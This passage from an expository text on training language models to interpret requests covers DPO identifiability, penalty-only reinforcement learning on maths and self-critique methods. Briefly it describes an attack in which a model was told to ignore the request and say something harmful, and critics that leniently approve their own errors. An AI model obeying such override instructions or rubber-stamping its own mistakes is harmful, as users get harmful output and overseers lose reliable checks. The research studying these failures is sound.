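Kim and colleagues prove that a DPO loss has many minimisers if the data don't cover all responses. The loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of the responses in the data, so one can shrink those probabilities by the same factor and distribute the rest among other responses in any way without changing the loss. If the data for the cover-letter request compare only opinions with rewrites, a model that gives opinions with a probability of 0.80 and rewrites with 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives opinions with 0.08, rewrites with 0.02 and corrections with 0.90. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to collect new samples during training, so that the corrections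 show up in the data.

New samples can't remove the other part, which concerns what happens inside the network. Every loss in this section depends on the parameters only through the probabilities of responses. Imagine two networks. The first takes "Can you look over my cover letter?" as a request for an opinion and gives one. The second still takes it as a request for a rewrite, but has learned to give comments instead whenever the words "look over" appear. If both assign the same probabilities to every response on all the training requests, then

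L(first network) = L(second network)

for fine-tuning, for the penalty and for DPO, however many samples the model draws. For self-distillation the networks must also agree when they see the extra context, which is a stronger condition, but nothing prevents it from holding. This is an *identification problem*: the data are consistent with more than one explanation, and the loss has the same value for all of them. By the definitions used here, training has repaired the misreading in the first network and suppressed it in the second.

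The outcome still depends on the network that training starts from. Training moves in small steps, and the gradient with respect to the parameters depends on how the network computes its outputs, even where the loss does not. If the pretrained model already distinguishes people who want opinions from people who want edits, a small change that uses this distinction may be easier to reach than a new rule about the words "look over". If it doesn't, the rule may be easier to reach. The loss at the end of training is not evidence for one over the other.

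More varied training requests narrow the range of networks that fit the data. The rule about "look over" fails once the data include "Could you cast an eye over this?" from someone who wants an opinion, or "look over my speech, change whatever you like" from someone who wants it rewritten. The second network then has a higher loss, and training will change it, perhaps into the first network or perhaps into one with a longer list of rules. Some such list will fit any finite set of requests, so a network that uses it can be distinguished from the first network only by a request outside the set to which the two respond differently.

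## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

To judge whether training has improved a model's reading of requests like "Can you look over my cover letter?", someone has to find out what each person wanted, which is slow and expensive. In mathematics, a program can mark every response at almost no cost by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. Researchers can therefore train several copies of a model on the same problems and change one ingredient at a time, such as whether training uses wrong responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, warns that a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong for writing the answer in an unexpected format. But the same program marks every copy, so comparisons between them are still fairly reliable.

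### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues used this set-up to separate the effects of rewards and penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked them. They trained one copy of the model only on the correct responses, making those more likely, and another only on the incorrect ones, making those less likely. For comparison, they also ran PPO and a related method, GRPO, which train on both correct and incorrect responses.

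They measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they drew n = 256 responses to each test problem, counted the correct ones, c, and averaged this over the problems:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random are all wrong. With four responses, one of them correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can find the answer in 256 tries. The table gives Pass@k for these two values of k and one in between, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder American competition.

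| Trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
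| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Both, rewards at a tenth of full weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of the best method. Training on rewards alone did nearly as well on a single attempt, but with four or more attempts, the resulting model solved fewer MATH problems than the starting model. The rewards took probability from correct solutions that the model hadn't sampled, and its responses quickly became less varied. Responses from the model trained on penalties alone stayed almost as varied as the starting model's. The AIME results show a similar pattern but are noisier because the competition has only 30 problems. The gap between 46.7 and 53.3 per cent is two problems.

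With 256 attempts at each MATH problem, the penalty-only copy and the untrained model both scored 96.9 per cent. The penalties made correct answers more frequent without increasing the share of problems the model could solve at all.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea more directly with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that can write out long reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or skip this step (non-thinking mode). They trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, knowing that it already had a strong ability that this mode didn't use. Penalty-only training brought its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent and GRPO brought it to 93.9 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent in thinking mode before this training. Penalties allowed the model to shift to a better way of answering that it was already capable of. Reward-only training reinforced the way it was already answering and failed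 to improve it, and with several attempts the model did markedly worse on MATH than before.

This is encouraging for models that can already tell whether someone wants an opinion on a letter or a rewrite, but rewrite out of habit. Penalising the unwanted rewrites could get them to use that ability, which would count as repair. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same from a model that can't tell the difference.

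Performance also declined noticeably when training with penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. Adding the rewards back at a tenth of their weight prevented the decline. Both models came from the Qwen family, which is known for strong reasoning, so a model that starts with weaker reasoning may gain less.

### Rejection sampling and problems the model always gets wrong

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the method behind the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, samples several responses to the same problem and compares each response's reward r with those of the group:

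advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, can use the raw reward instead, in which case four wrong answers are all penalized.

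Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared these methods with rejection sampling that kept only correct responses. They drew training problems from a set of about 860,000 and sampled four responses to each problem. Plain rejection sampling raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three maths tests from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent. A refined version, which limited the size of each update and corrected for the fact that some samples came from a slightly older state of the model, reached 56.1 per cent, and GRPO reached 56.3. With Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another family, the refined version reached 27.6 per cent and GRPO 28.4. Rejection sampling therefore gave most of the benefit without penalising any responses. The refined version learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds, when its responses had become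 much less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues then added GRPO's features to REINFORCE one at a time, using the Llama model, to find the source of GRPO's advantage. Dropping the problems on which all four responses were wrong gave the largest improvement. Dropping only the problems on which all four were right did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. With both kinds of problem dropped, REINFORCE scored 56.4 per cent on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, slightly above GRPO. Much of GRPO's benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring both kinds of problem.

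This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose penalty-only copy also trained on problems it got entirely wrong. The number of such problems may explain the difference. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time will fail all four attempts 41 per cent of the time, whereas one that solves it 63 per cent of the time will almost never fail eight in a row. The Llama model started at 26 per cent on a selection of 500 MATH problems, and Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model started at 63 per cent on the MATH test set. Since a penalty shifts probability to answers that were already likely, it should help more when correct answers are common. The two papers also measured performance differently. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy on single attempts, where Zhu and colleagues' reward-only copy also did well.

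Penalties may also play a different role when training combines them with rewards. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* found that penalties mainly offset the rewards in PPO, and also in GRPO on a task of calling software functions. When models were trained on penalties alone to forget certain facts, the penalties moved them steadily towards their final responses. The offsetting fits the idea that penalties keep a model exploring when rewards would make it settle too early, but it also means that results from penalty-only training may not carry over to the mixed methods most developers use.

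In DPO, where penalties help to shape the final responses late in training, this effect appeared on requests from a different dataset but not on new requests from the training dataset. Repair requires a change that carries over to new requests, so penalties might matter more for repair than tests on requests similar to the training ones suggest. But these measurements only track how the model responds after training, not whether those responses are right.

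### Whose mistakes to train on

Tajwar and colleagues present evidence that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare. Some of it comes from tasks that a program can check by counting. In one task, the model had to write the shortest response it could, which it seldom did before training. In another, it had to stay close to the average length in its data, which it often did already. Taking fresh samples more often sped up learning on the first task but hardly affected the second. Samples could also be reused to some extent. PPO, which limits the influence of outdated samples, could make eight updates on the same batch without performing much worse. A form of rejection sampling improved with a second update but got worse with too many.

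These experiments date from 2024, and researchers have since studied what makes an individual mistake worth training on. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the rejected response matters little. They collected five responses to each request, ranked them with a reward model, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on different preference pairs drawn from them. When the best response was preferred, rejecting the second-best instead of the worst lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, only from 36.5 to 33.6. When the worst response was rejected, preferring the fourth-best instead of the best lowered the score from 36.5 to 25.8. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 per cent in all these cases.

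Pan and colleagues still found some use for the model's own bad responses. When these made up 10 per cent of the data and the preferred responses were good, the chat score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and maths accuracy from 80.8 to 82.2 per cent. The gains were much smaller when the preferred responses were poor. For misreadings, this suggests that the preferred response has to do the intended task, since even a perfect correction of a letter teaches the model little about giving opinions. The rejected response may matter more for misreadings than it did here. The reward model ranked general quality, so the five responses to a request may all have done the same task, and the experiment may not have compared different readings of the request.

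Wrong answers mattered more in Hamdan and Yuret's *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025). They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong answers. They scored each option on a new question by taking its log-probability under the first copy and subtracting its log-probability under the second, so options that resembled wrong answers scored lower. With Mistral-7B, accuracy was 60 per cent before training, 66 per cent with the first copy alone and 81 per cent with both. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much science, and Hamdan and Yuret conclude that it already had the knowledge.

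The researchers also varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss is "salt water", an irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", and an unrelated one is "is playing the piano". Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers brought accuracy to about 70 per cent. The second copy may have learned partly what wrong options look like. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the right ending for a text, and a language model wrote the wrong endings. Accuracy there rose from 83 to 96 per cent, but some of that gain could come from recognising machine-written text. The method only scores the options it is given, so it doesn't show what a model would write after such training.

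Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on models that write full solutions. They trained a separate model by rewarding it for convincing, well-reasoned solutions with wrong answers. They then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected ones were either its own mistakes or the separate model's convincing wrong solutions. The scores below are averages over seven tests.

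| Model | Before DPO | DPO with its own mistakes | DPO with convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The convincing mistakes improved all three models, but only by 0.24 to 0.55 points, less than the average gain of 2.03 per cent that the abstract reports. The drop with the models' own mistakes is more striking, and Di and colleagues attribute it to the quality of those mistakes. Most were obvious lapses in logic, whereas the convincing solutions more often used a wrong fact or theorem in reasoning that looked sound. A model's own mistakes can still be useful, since Zhu and colleagues got good results with them by drawing new samples throughout training, while Di and colleagues used a fixed set.

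The result also complicates the advice to avoid similar pairs. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response when the network represents both responses in much the same way, and a convincing wrong solution should resemble a right one. In maths, the small difference between them is the error. An unwanted rewrite of a letter can also be convincing, because it may be an excellent response to the wrong task. A useful pair would match it with an equally good response to the right task, because if the rewrite is also badly written, the model may learn only to write better rewrites.

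### From wrong sums to misread requests

None of these experiments tested whether training made models better at working out what a person wanted. The maths problems are stated fairly clearly, and checking only the final answer does not distinguish a misread question from a multiplication error. Di and colleagues included misunderstanding the problem in their list of error types, but they used the list to describe the training examples, not to measure which errors the trained models still made.

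The most important difference from tasks like arithmetic is that the right response to a cover letter depends on what the person wants. Suppose 100 people send the same request with no other context, and 50 want corrections, 30 want an opinion and 20 want a rewrite. If the reward is 1 for the intended task and −1 for any other, corrections earn 0 on average, opinions −0.4 and rewrites −0.6. Training will push the model towards correcting every letter, which is the wrong task for half of the people. A clarifying question could serve all 100, but training will encourage it only if the grading gives credit for asking.

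Pass@k is also weaker evidence of ability when the task is to infer what someone wants than when it is to solve a math problem. A model that solves a hard competition problem once in 64 attempts probably has some of the ability it needs. But a model that gives an opinion 10 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking, has a more than 99 per cent chance of giving at least one in 64 attempts. To show that it can identify who wants an opinion, a model has to give opinions more often to people who want them than to people who don't.

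Researchers can build a checker for how a model reads requests by writing requests whose acceptable readings they know in advance. In ordinary use, the best available check can often reject a response but can't approve it. For example, if someone asks a model not to edit their letter, a program can reliably detect that the model returned an edited version. But a response that leaves the letter alone might still be wrong, because it might summarize the letter when the person wanted an opinion.

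Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that can show an answer is wrong but not that it is right. They worked mostly on programming problems, using the few example tests that come with each one. A program that fails any of these tests is certainly wrong, but between 20 and 67 per cent of the programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the model and the problem set. Rewarding every pass would therefore reinforce many mistakes, so their method only penalises failures. It multiplies each penalty by the share of responses to the same problem that passed, so a problem on which every response fails has no effect on training. Averaged over five sets of problems in code, logic and maths, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9 per cent of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9 per cent after GRPO and 52.9 per cent after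 the new method. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 44.9, 48.3 and 52.1 per cent.

Users' reactions are similarly lopsided. A complaint is usually decent evidence that something went wrong, while silence is weak evidence that the model did the right task. Penalising the responses that people complain about, without rewarding the rest, would fit that pattern. Complaints are less reliable than failed tests, though, because people also object to poor execution. A model that checks its own work may miss most of its errors. When Xu and colleagues had the model check its own solutions to the maths problems, about 96 per cent of the solutions it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 9 to 13 per cent of the wrong ones.

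The safeguards that work in maths would also skip the requests that a model misreads most consistently. GRPO, the filtering that Xiong and colleagues tested and the weighting by passes all exclude a request from training when every sampled response is wrong. If the user wants an opinion and the model gives one 10 per cent of the time, eight samples will contain none in 43 per cent of cases, and more often if opinions are rarer. Penalising the wrong responses anyway would mostly make the next most likely misreading more common. For such requests, the training data need at least one response that does the intended task, from a person, a better model or the same model after the user has explained what they meant.

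## Experiments in which the model criticises its own answers

Self-critique is meant to get an opinion on a letter from a model that hardly ever gives one. Nobody has to label each response, but the model has to notice, when it reviews its response, that it did the wrong task.

### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the best-known early version. They worked at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful responses. They went through these steps:

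1. A model trained only to be helpful responded to a request designed to draw out harmful content. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. A fixed instruction told the same model to identify ways in which its response was harmful, unethical or illegal. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction told it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The rewrite advised against the hacking.
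4. The model repeated the critique and the rewrite, up to four rewrites per request. Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and rewrites, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful responses.
6. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of about 183,000 harmful requests. A judging model read a principle and chose the better response, which turned the two into a preference pair.
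7. A reward model learned from these pairs and from human judgements of helpfulness, and then scored responses during reinforcement learning.

People who compared the models in conversation judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The final models also almost never dodged a question. Too much training made them harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

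Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models' rewrites scored about as well without a critique. Rewriting still improved the answers, probably because the instruction already named the kind of fault to remove. The model had also understood what the user wanted to do with the wifi. An instruction to "fix anything the person didn't want" would be much less help with a cover letter, because the model would still have to work out what the person wanted.

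This procedure is now four years old, and Anthropic has changed it considerably. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to write training data for later versions of itself, including conversations where the document might apply, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses. The model therefore still produces and judges some of its own training examples, though the announcement gives no measurements of how well this works.

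### Training on explanations of mistakes

Constitutional AI dropped the bad responses before fine-tuning. In *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept them and trained Alpaca-7B, a model with no safety training, to explain what was wrong with them. They called this method mistake analysis.

The researchers first got the model to produce harmful responses by adding words such as "harmful" and "unethical" to the prompt. Next, they told the model that each response might be harmful and asked it to explain why. They then fine-tuned the model to write these explanations from the request and the harmful response alone, without being told that the response might be harmful. The training data also included ordinary good responses. When they used the fine-tuned model, they reminded it to be harmless.

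The table gives the share of harmless responses to 1,523 harmful test requests. GPT-4 graded the responses and people checked the grades.

| Training | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5 |
| Good responses only | 63.0 |
| Critique and revision of its own bad responses | 61.3 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 64.1 |
| Good responses and explanations, written with the hint | 72.4 |
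| Good responses and explanations, written without the hint | 63.3 |

Helpfulness on ordinary requests stayed about the same. The method also worked on ChatGLM-6B, a model with some safety training. The researchers attacked it with instructions to ignore the original request and say something harmful. After this training, it responded harmlessly to 85.3 per cent of the attacks, against 77.2 per cent after training on good responses alone, although the test had only 136 attacks.

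The last row of the table matters most for misreadings. It shows that training on the model's explanations added almost nothing to training on good responses when nobody told the model that the response was likely to be bad. Chen and colleagues could give this hint because they had deliberately produced harmful responses. With real cover letters, someone would first have to find the responses that did the wrong task, which the model was supposed to do.

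### Whether errors are easier to recognise than to avoid

The main argument for self-critique is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still see that a finished grid has two sevens in one row. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by having three models respond to 500 harmful requests and then analyse their own responses. GPT-4 marked the analyses higher than the responses for all three models. But analyses and responses are different kinds of text, so the same mark for each doesn't necessarily reflect the same level of skill.

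Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran a better test with 37 models and nine sets of problems whose answers a program could check. They measured how much a critic would help with rejection sampling:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a critic accepts 54 of those along with 32 of the 40 wrong ones. About 63 per cent of the accepted answers are right, only 3 points more than without the critic. If the critic accepted just 8 of the wrong answers, about 87 per cent would be right, a gain of 27 points.

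Gains were largest in maths and logic, where checking can take much less work than solving. They were smaller on questions about facts, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and for strong reasoning models the gain was close to zero. Lu and colleagues suspect these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's responses but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

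Criticising an answer is easier than writing a good one for some misread requests, but not all. If someone shared a letter for advice and wrote "don't change anything", a critic can compare the two versions of the letter, which is easier than giving good advice on it. If they only wrote "can you look over this?", the critic has to infer what they wanted, which takes the same ability the model needed to answer well.

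Working out exactly what a task requires can be harder than doing it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could turn programming problems into formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. The model wrote wrong specifications for 245 problems. The researchers could test its programs on 187 of these, and it solved 153 of them. A critic that relied on the model's specifications would have checked many correct programs against the wrong requirements.

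Models can also be poor at spotting errors when they are given the answer. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave Qwen3 models a full worked solution to a maths problem and a partial solution that contained an error. The models went on to solve the problem 75 to 89 per cent of the time. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, they flagged only 13 to 26 per cent of the flawed ones. Some of the misses were replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. Even so, the models seem to have solved the problem afresh from the worked solution more often than they found the mistake.

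Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reconsidered their answers to multiple-choice questions. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly identify their errors, but their accuracy barely changed. One model went from 75.0 to 74.1 per cent, and reached only 77.6 per cent with outside help in identifying which answers to revise. Similarly, a model might recognise that it was wrong to rewrite the letter, but then correct the letter's mistakes instead of giving an opinion.

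### When the critic shares the misreading

The main objection is that a critic with the same misreading will approve the wrong response. Suppose 100 people ask a model to "look over" their letters, all wanting an opinion, and it writes 60 rewrites, 30 corrections and 10 opinions. If the model also interprets "look over" as "rewrite" when it criticises these responses, it may accept the 60 rewrites and reject the 10 opinions for failing to do the task. Rejection sampling would then train the model to rewrite every letter.

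Several studies show that models acting as critics are too lenient towards errors like their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were. Lu and colleagues found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

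A critic model from another company can share a misreading too. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), someone asked, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The intended question was who plays the girl in the 2003 film. Olmo2-13B answered that the two characters have no names, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked this correct, even though it had the reference answer. This was the only error among the 30 judgements the researchers checked, but it matters here because the answer was right for the more obvious reading, and nothing in it looked wrong.

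Self-critics aren't always too lenient, however. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad maths problems, and it got 52 right. Both Gemini and gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, then reviewed the solutions. After each rejection, Gemini had one chance to revise its answer. The last two columns below are calculated from Tanveer's counts.

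| Critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Rejected answers that were right | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 18 | 31% | 83% |
| Model from another family | 27 | 1 | 4% | 71% |

The other model's reviews raised accuracy from 52 to 64 per cent, and self-review raised it to 58 per cent. The gain from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two critics. Self-review corrected few wrong answers. It also led the model to replace three right answers with wrong ones, and the number was this low mainly because the model ignored most of the mistaken objections.

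The counts also suggest that the best critic depends on how training uses its verdicts. The self-critic would have been the better filter for rejection sampling, since 83 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. But almost a third of the answers it rejected were also correct, and training that penalised rejected answers would have penalised those too. This is a small pilot, and both critics saw only the end of long solutions. The other model also looked more lenient than it was, because 16 per cent of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

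### A fresh context, more information or a different critic

One remedy is to have the same model review the response in a new conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made a mistake. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

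blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model corrects 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 20 per cent of those in its own responses, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models without special reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3 per cent, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't.

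But Tsui had planted these errors, which makes them off-policy. When he took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A model may easily spot "1 + 1 = 3" in someone else's message because it would never make that mistake itself. A misreading, however, comes from the model's own understanding of the request, so moving the response to a new conversation may not help much if the model reads "look over" the same way there.

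The results for whole documents are also modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors a review finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6 per cent, clearly better than the 21.7 per cent for a second review in the original conversation. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1 per cent, and the difference between that and the new conversation's score could be due to chance.

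A new conversation can still keep a model's earlier criticism from biasing its scores. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes gave a rewrite a higher score after seeing its own earlier criticism, regardless of the rewrite's quality, so they had it score the original and the rewrite separately.

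The information a critic has may matter more than the context in which it reads the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with different information on seven datasets and concluded that the information made more difference than the choice of judge. Giving a judge the material that the answer was based on raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points. When a judge didn't have the material that the answer had to respect, acting on its reports led to worse instruction following than sending no reports. For the cover letter, that material would include the rest of the conversation and anything the person had written about the kind of help they wanted.

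A written principle helps when it states a requirement that the model tends to miss. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) shows this with small programs written from incomplete descriptions. One program, which had to split an amount of money between a number of people, returned an empty list instead of reporting an error when the number was zero. A model left to invent its own tests never tried such inputs, but a written list of rules included them. A rule such as "Don't edit the text unless the person asks for edits" would help in the same way with letters. But the critic would misapply it to someone who writes "look over my speech, change whatever you like" if it didn't recognise this as a request for edits.

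A critic can also benefit from seeing several responses at once, because different attempts make competing interpretations explicit. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists this among the reasons a model can be a useful checker of its own responses. A critic that sees a rewrite, a correction and an opinion side by side has a reason to ask which one the person wanted. If all the attempts are rewrites, comparing them won't show the critic any other interpretation.

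Using a different model helps more reliably, though it is unclear whether the gain comes from the difference between the models or from their ability. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the experiment with planted errors, which used documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a weaker model from another family was no better than Opus 4.6. Song also could not verify some of the older same-model records and excluded one run of doubtful origin.

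These results support self-critique mainly when the requirement is explicit and the model can check it separately from its first answer. When the request leaves the requirement open, a different critic is more likely to read it correctly, but models trained on similar text may all choose the same obvious reading.

### Showing an error is not the same as penalising it

Even when a critic finds the right error, training on the criticised answer can teach the model to repeat the error. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on code with security flaws. One version of the data presented the code as normal, and another surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Before training, 16.7 per cent of the model's programs had the flaws. This rose to 83.3 per cent after training on the code without warnings and 76.7 per cent after training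 on the code with warnings. The model trained on the warnings also attached one to every program it wrote.

This follows from the way fine-tuning works. If the training text contains a warning and then bad code, the loss has two parts:

−log P(warning, code | request) = −log P(warning | request) − log P(code | request, warning)

Reducing this loss makes both the warning and the code after it more likely. In the same way, fine-tuning a model on "Don't respond like this:" followed by an unwanted rewrite could teach it to write both the label and the rewrite. A penalty on the code has the opposite sign, so training makes the code less likely.

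The experiment covers only code and models with up to 3 billion parameters. The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each may rest on as few as 30 programs, which is too few to show that the warning had no effect. Describing the flaws in words, without any code, raised the rate only to 33.3 per cent.

Mistake analysis avoids this problem because the bad response is part of the input. Training makes the explanation more likely once the bad response is there, but it doesn't train the model to write the bad response. Hu and colleagues did include the bad response in what the model had to learn. For a request x, a first response y, a critique f and an improved response r, their loss was

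−log P(y, f, r | x) = −log P(y | x) − log P(f | x, y) − log P(r | x, y, f)

The first term trains the model to give the weaker response before criticising and improving it. The researchers used the improved response as the output, so users wouldn't see the weaker one, but the model still learned to begin with it.

In a second stage, Hu and colleagues paired the model's first responses with its improved versions as preference data for DPO, which does penalise the first responses. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 60.9 to 62.5 for the 13B model and from 74.1 to 75.1 for the 70B model. It fell from 54.4 to 53.4 for the 7B model, perhaps because that model's criticism wasn't good enough to learn from.

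Qiu and Agarwal ran a pilot to test whether training on good corrections teaches a model to recover from its own errors. GPT-5.6-Sol marked a mistake in each of the model's wrong solutions and wrote instructions for repairing it. The model then wrote a correction using these instructions and a worked solution, and the researchers kept only corrections that led to the right answer and made sense without them. They started from ordinary self-distillation, with the worked solution as the extra information, and replaced 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the updates with fine-tuning on the corrections.

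The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections for new questions. But when they had to continue from a mistake on their own, the models from all three mixtures did worse than with ordinary self-distillation. When they started from the original question, some did slightly better, but none consistently. Compared with no training, training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five competition tests, by 7.25 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

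The pilot used only 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other, and set aside 25 and 20 of them for testing. The untrained models already got 86 to 92 per cent of the test questions right, so there was little room to improve, and each test question was worth 4 or 5 percentage points.

Still, a model can easily get better at predicting corrections and remain poor at recovering from its mistakes. The researchers measure prediction by giving the model the correction so far and checking the probability it assigns to the next token, so it always has a correct beginning to build on. When it writes freely, it has to start the correction itself. A model could therefore become very good at continuing "Sorry, you only wanted my opinion" after an unwanted rewrite, and still hardly ever write those words unprompted. The training also doesn't directly make the unwanted rewrite less likely.

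## Experiments on ambiguous and negated requests

Without special training, language models rarely ask for clarification when they can't tell, for example, whether someone wants an opinion on a letter or a rewrite. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests that lacked essential information, which real users had sent to a commercial assistant. The models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11 per cent of cases.

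Models often seem able to notice when a question is ambiguous, though. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent, but most also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question itself, the models nearly always answered it, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. In maths, penalties worked well when a model had an ability it didn't normally use, and asking for clarification may be a similar case.

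### Penalising the guess

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, use the model's own guesses as negative examples. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), needs conversations with two kinds of label: whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn, and which answer the user finally needed. It starts by building a preference pair for each turn. The better response is the one in the dataset. The worse one comes from Gemini Ultra 1.0, which writes an answer where the assistant should ask, or a question where it should answer. Training then repeats these steps:

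1. The current model writes a reply.
2. A language model classifies the reply as a question or an answer.
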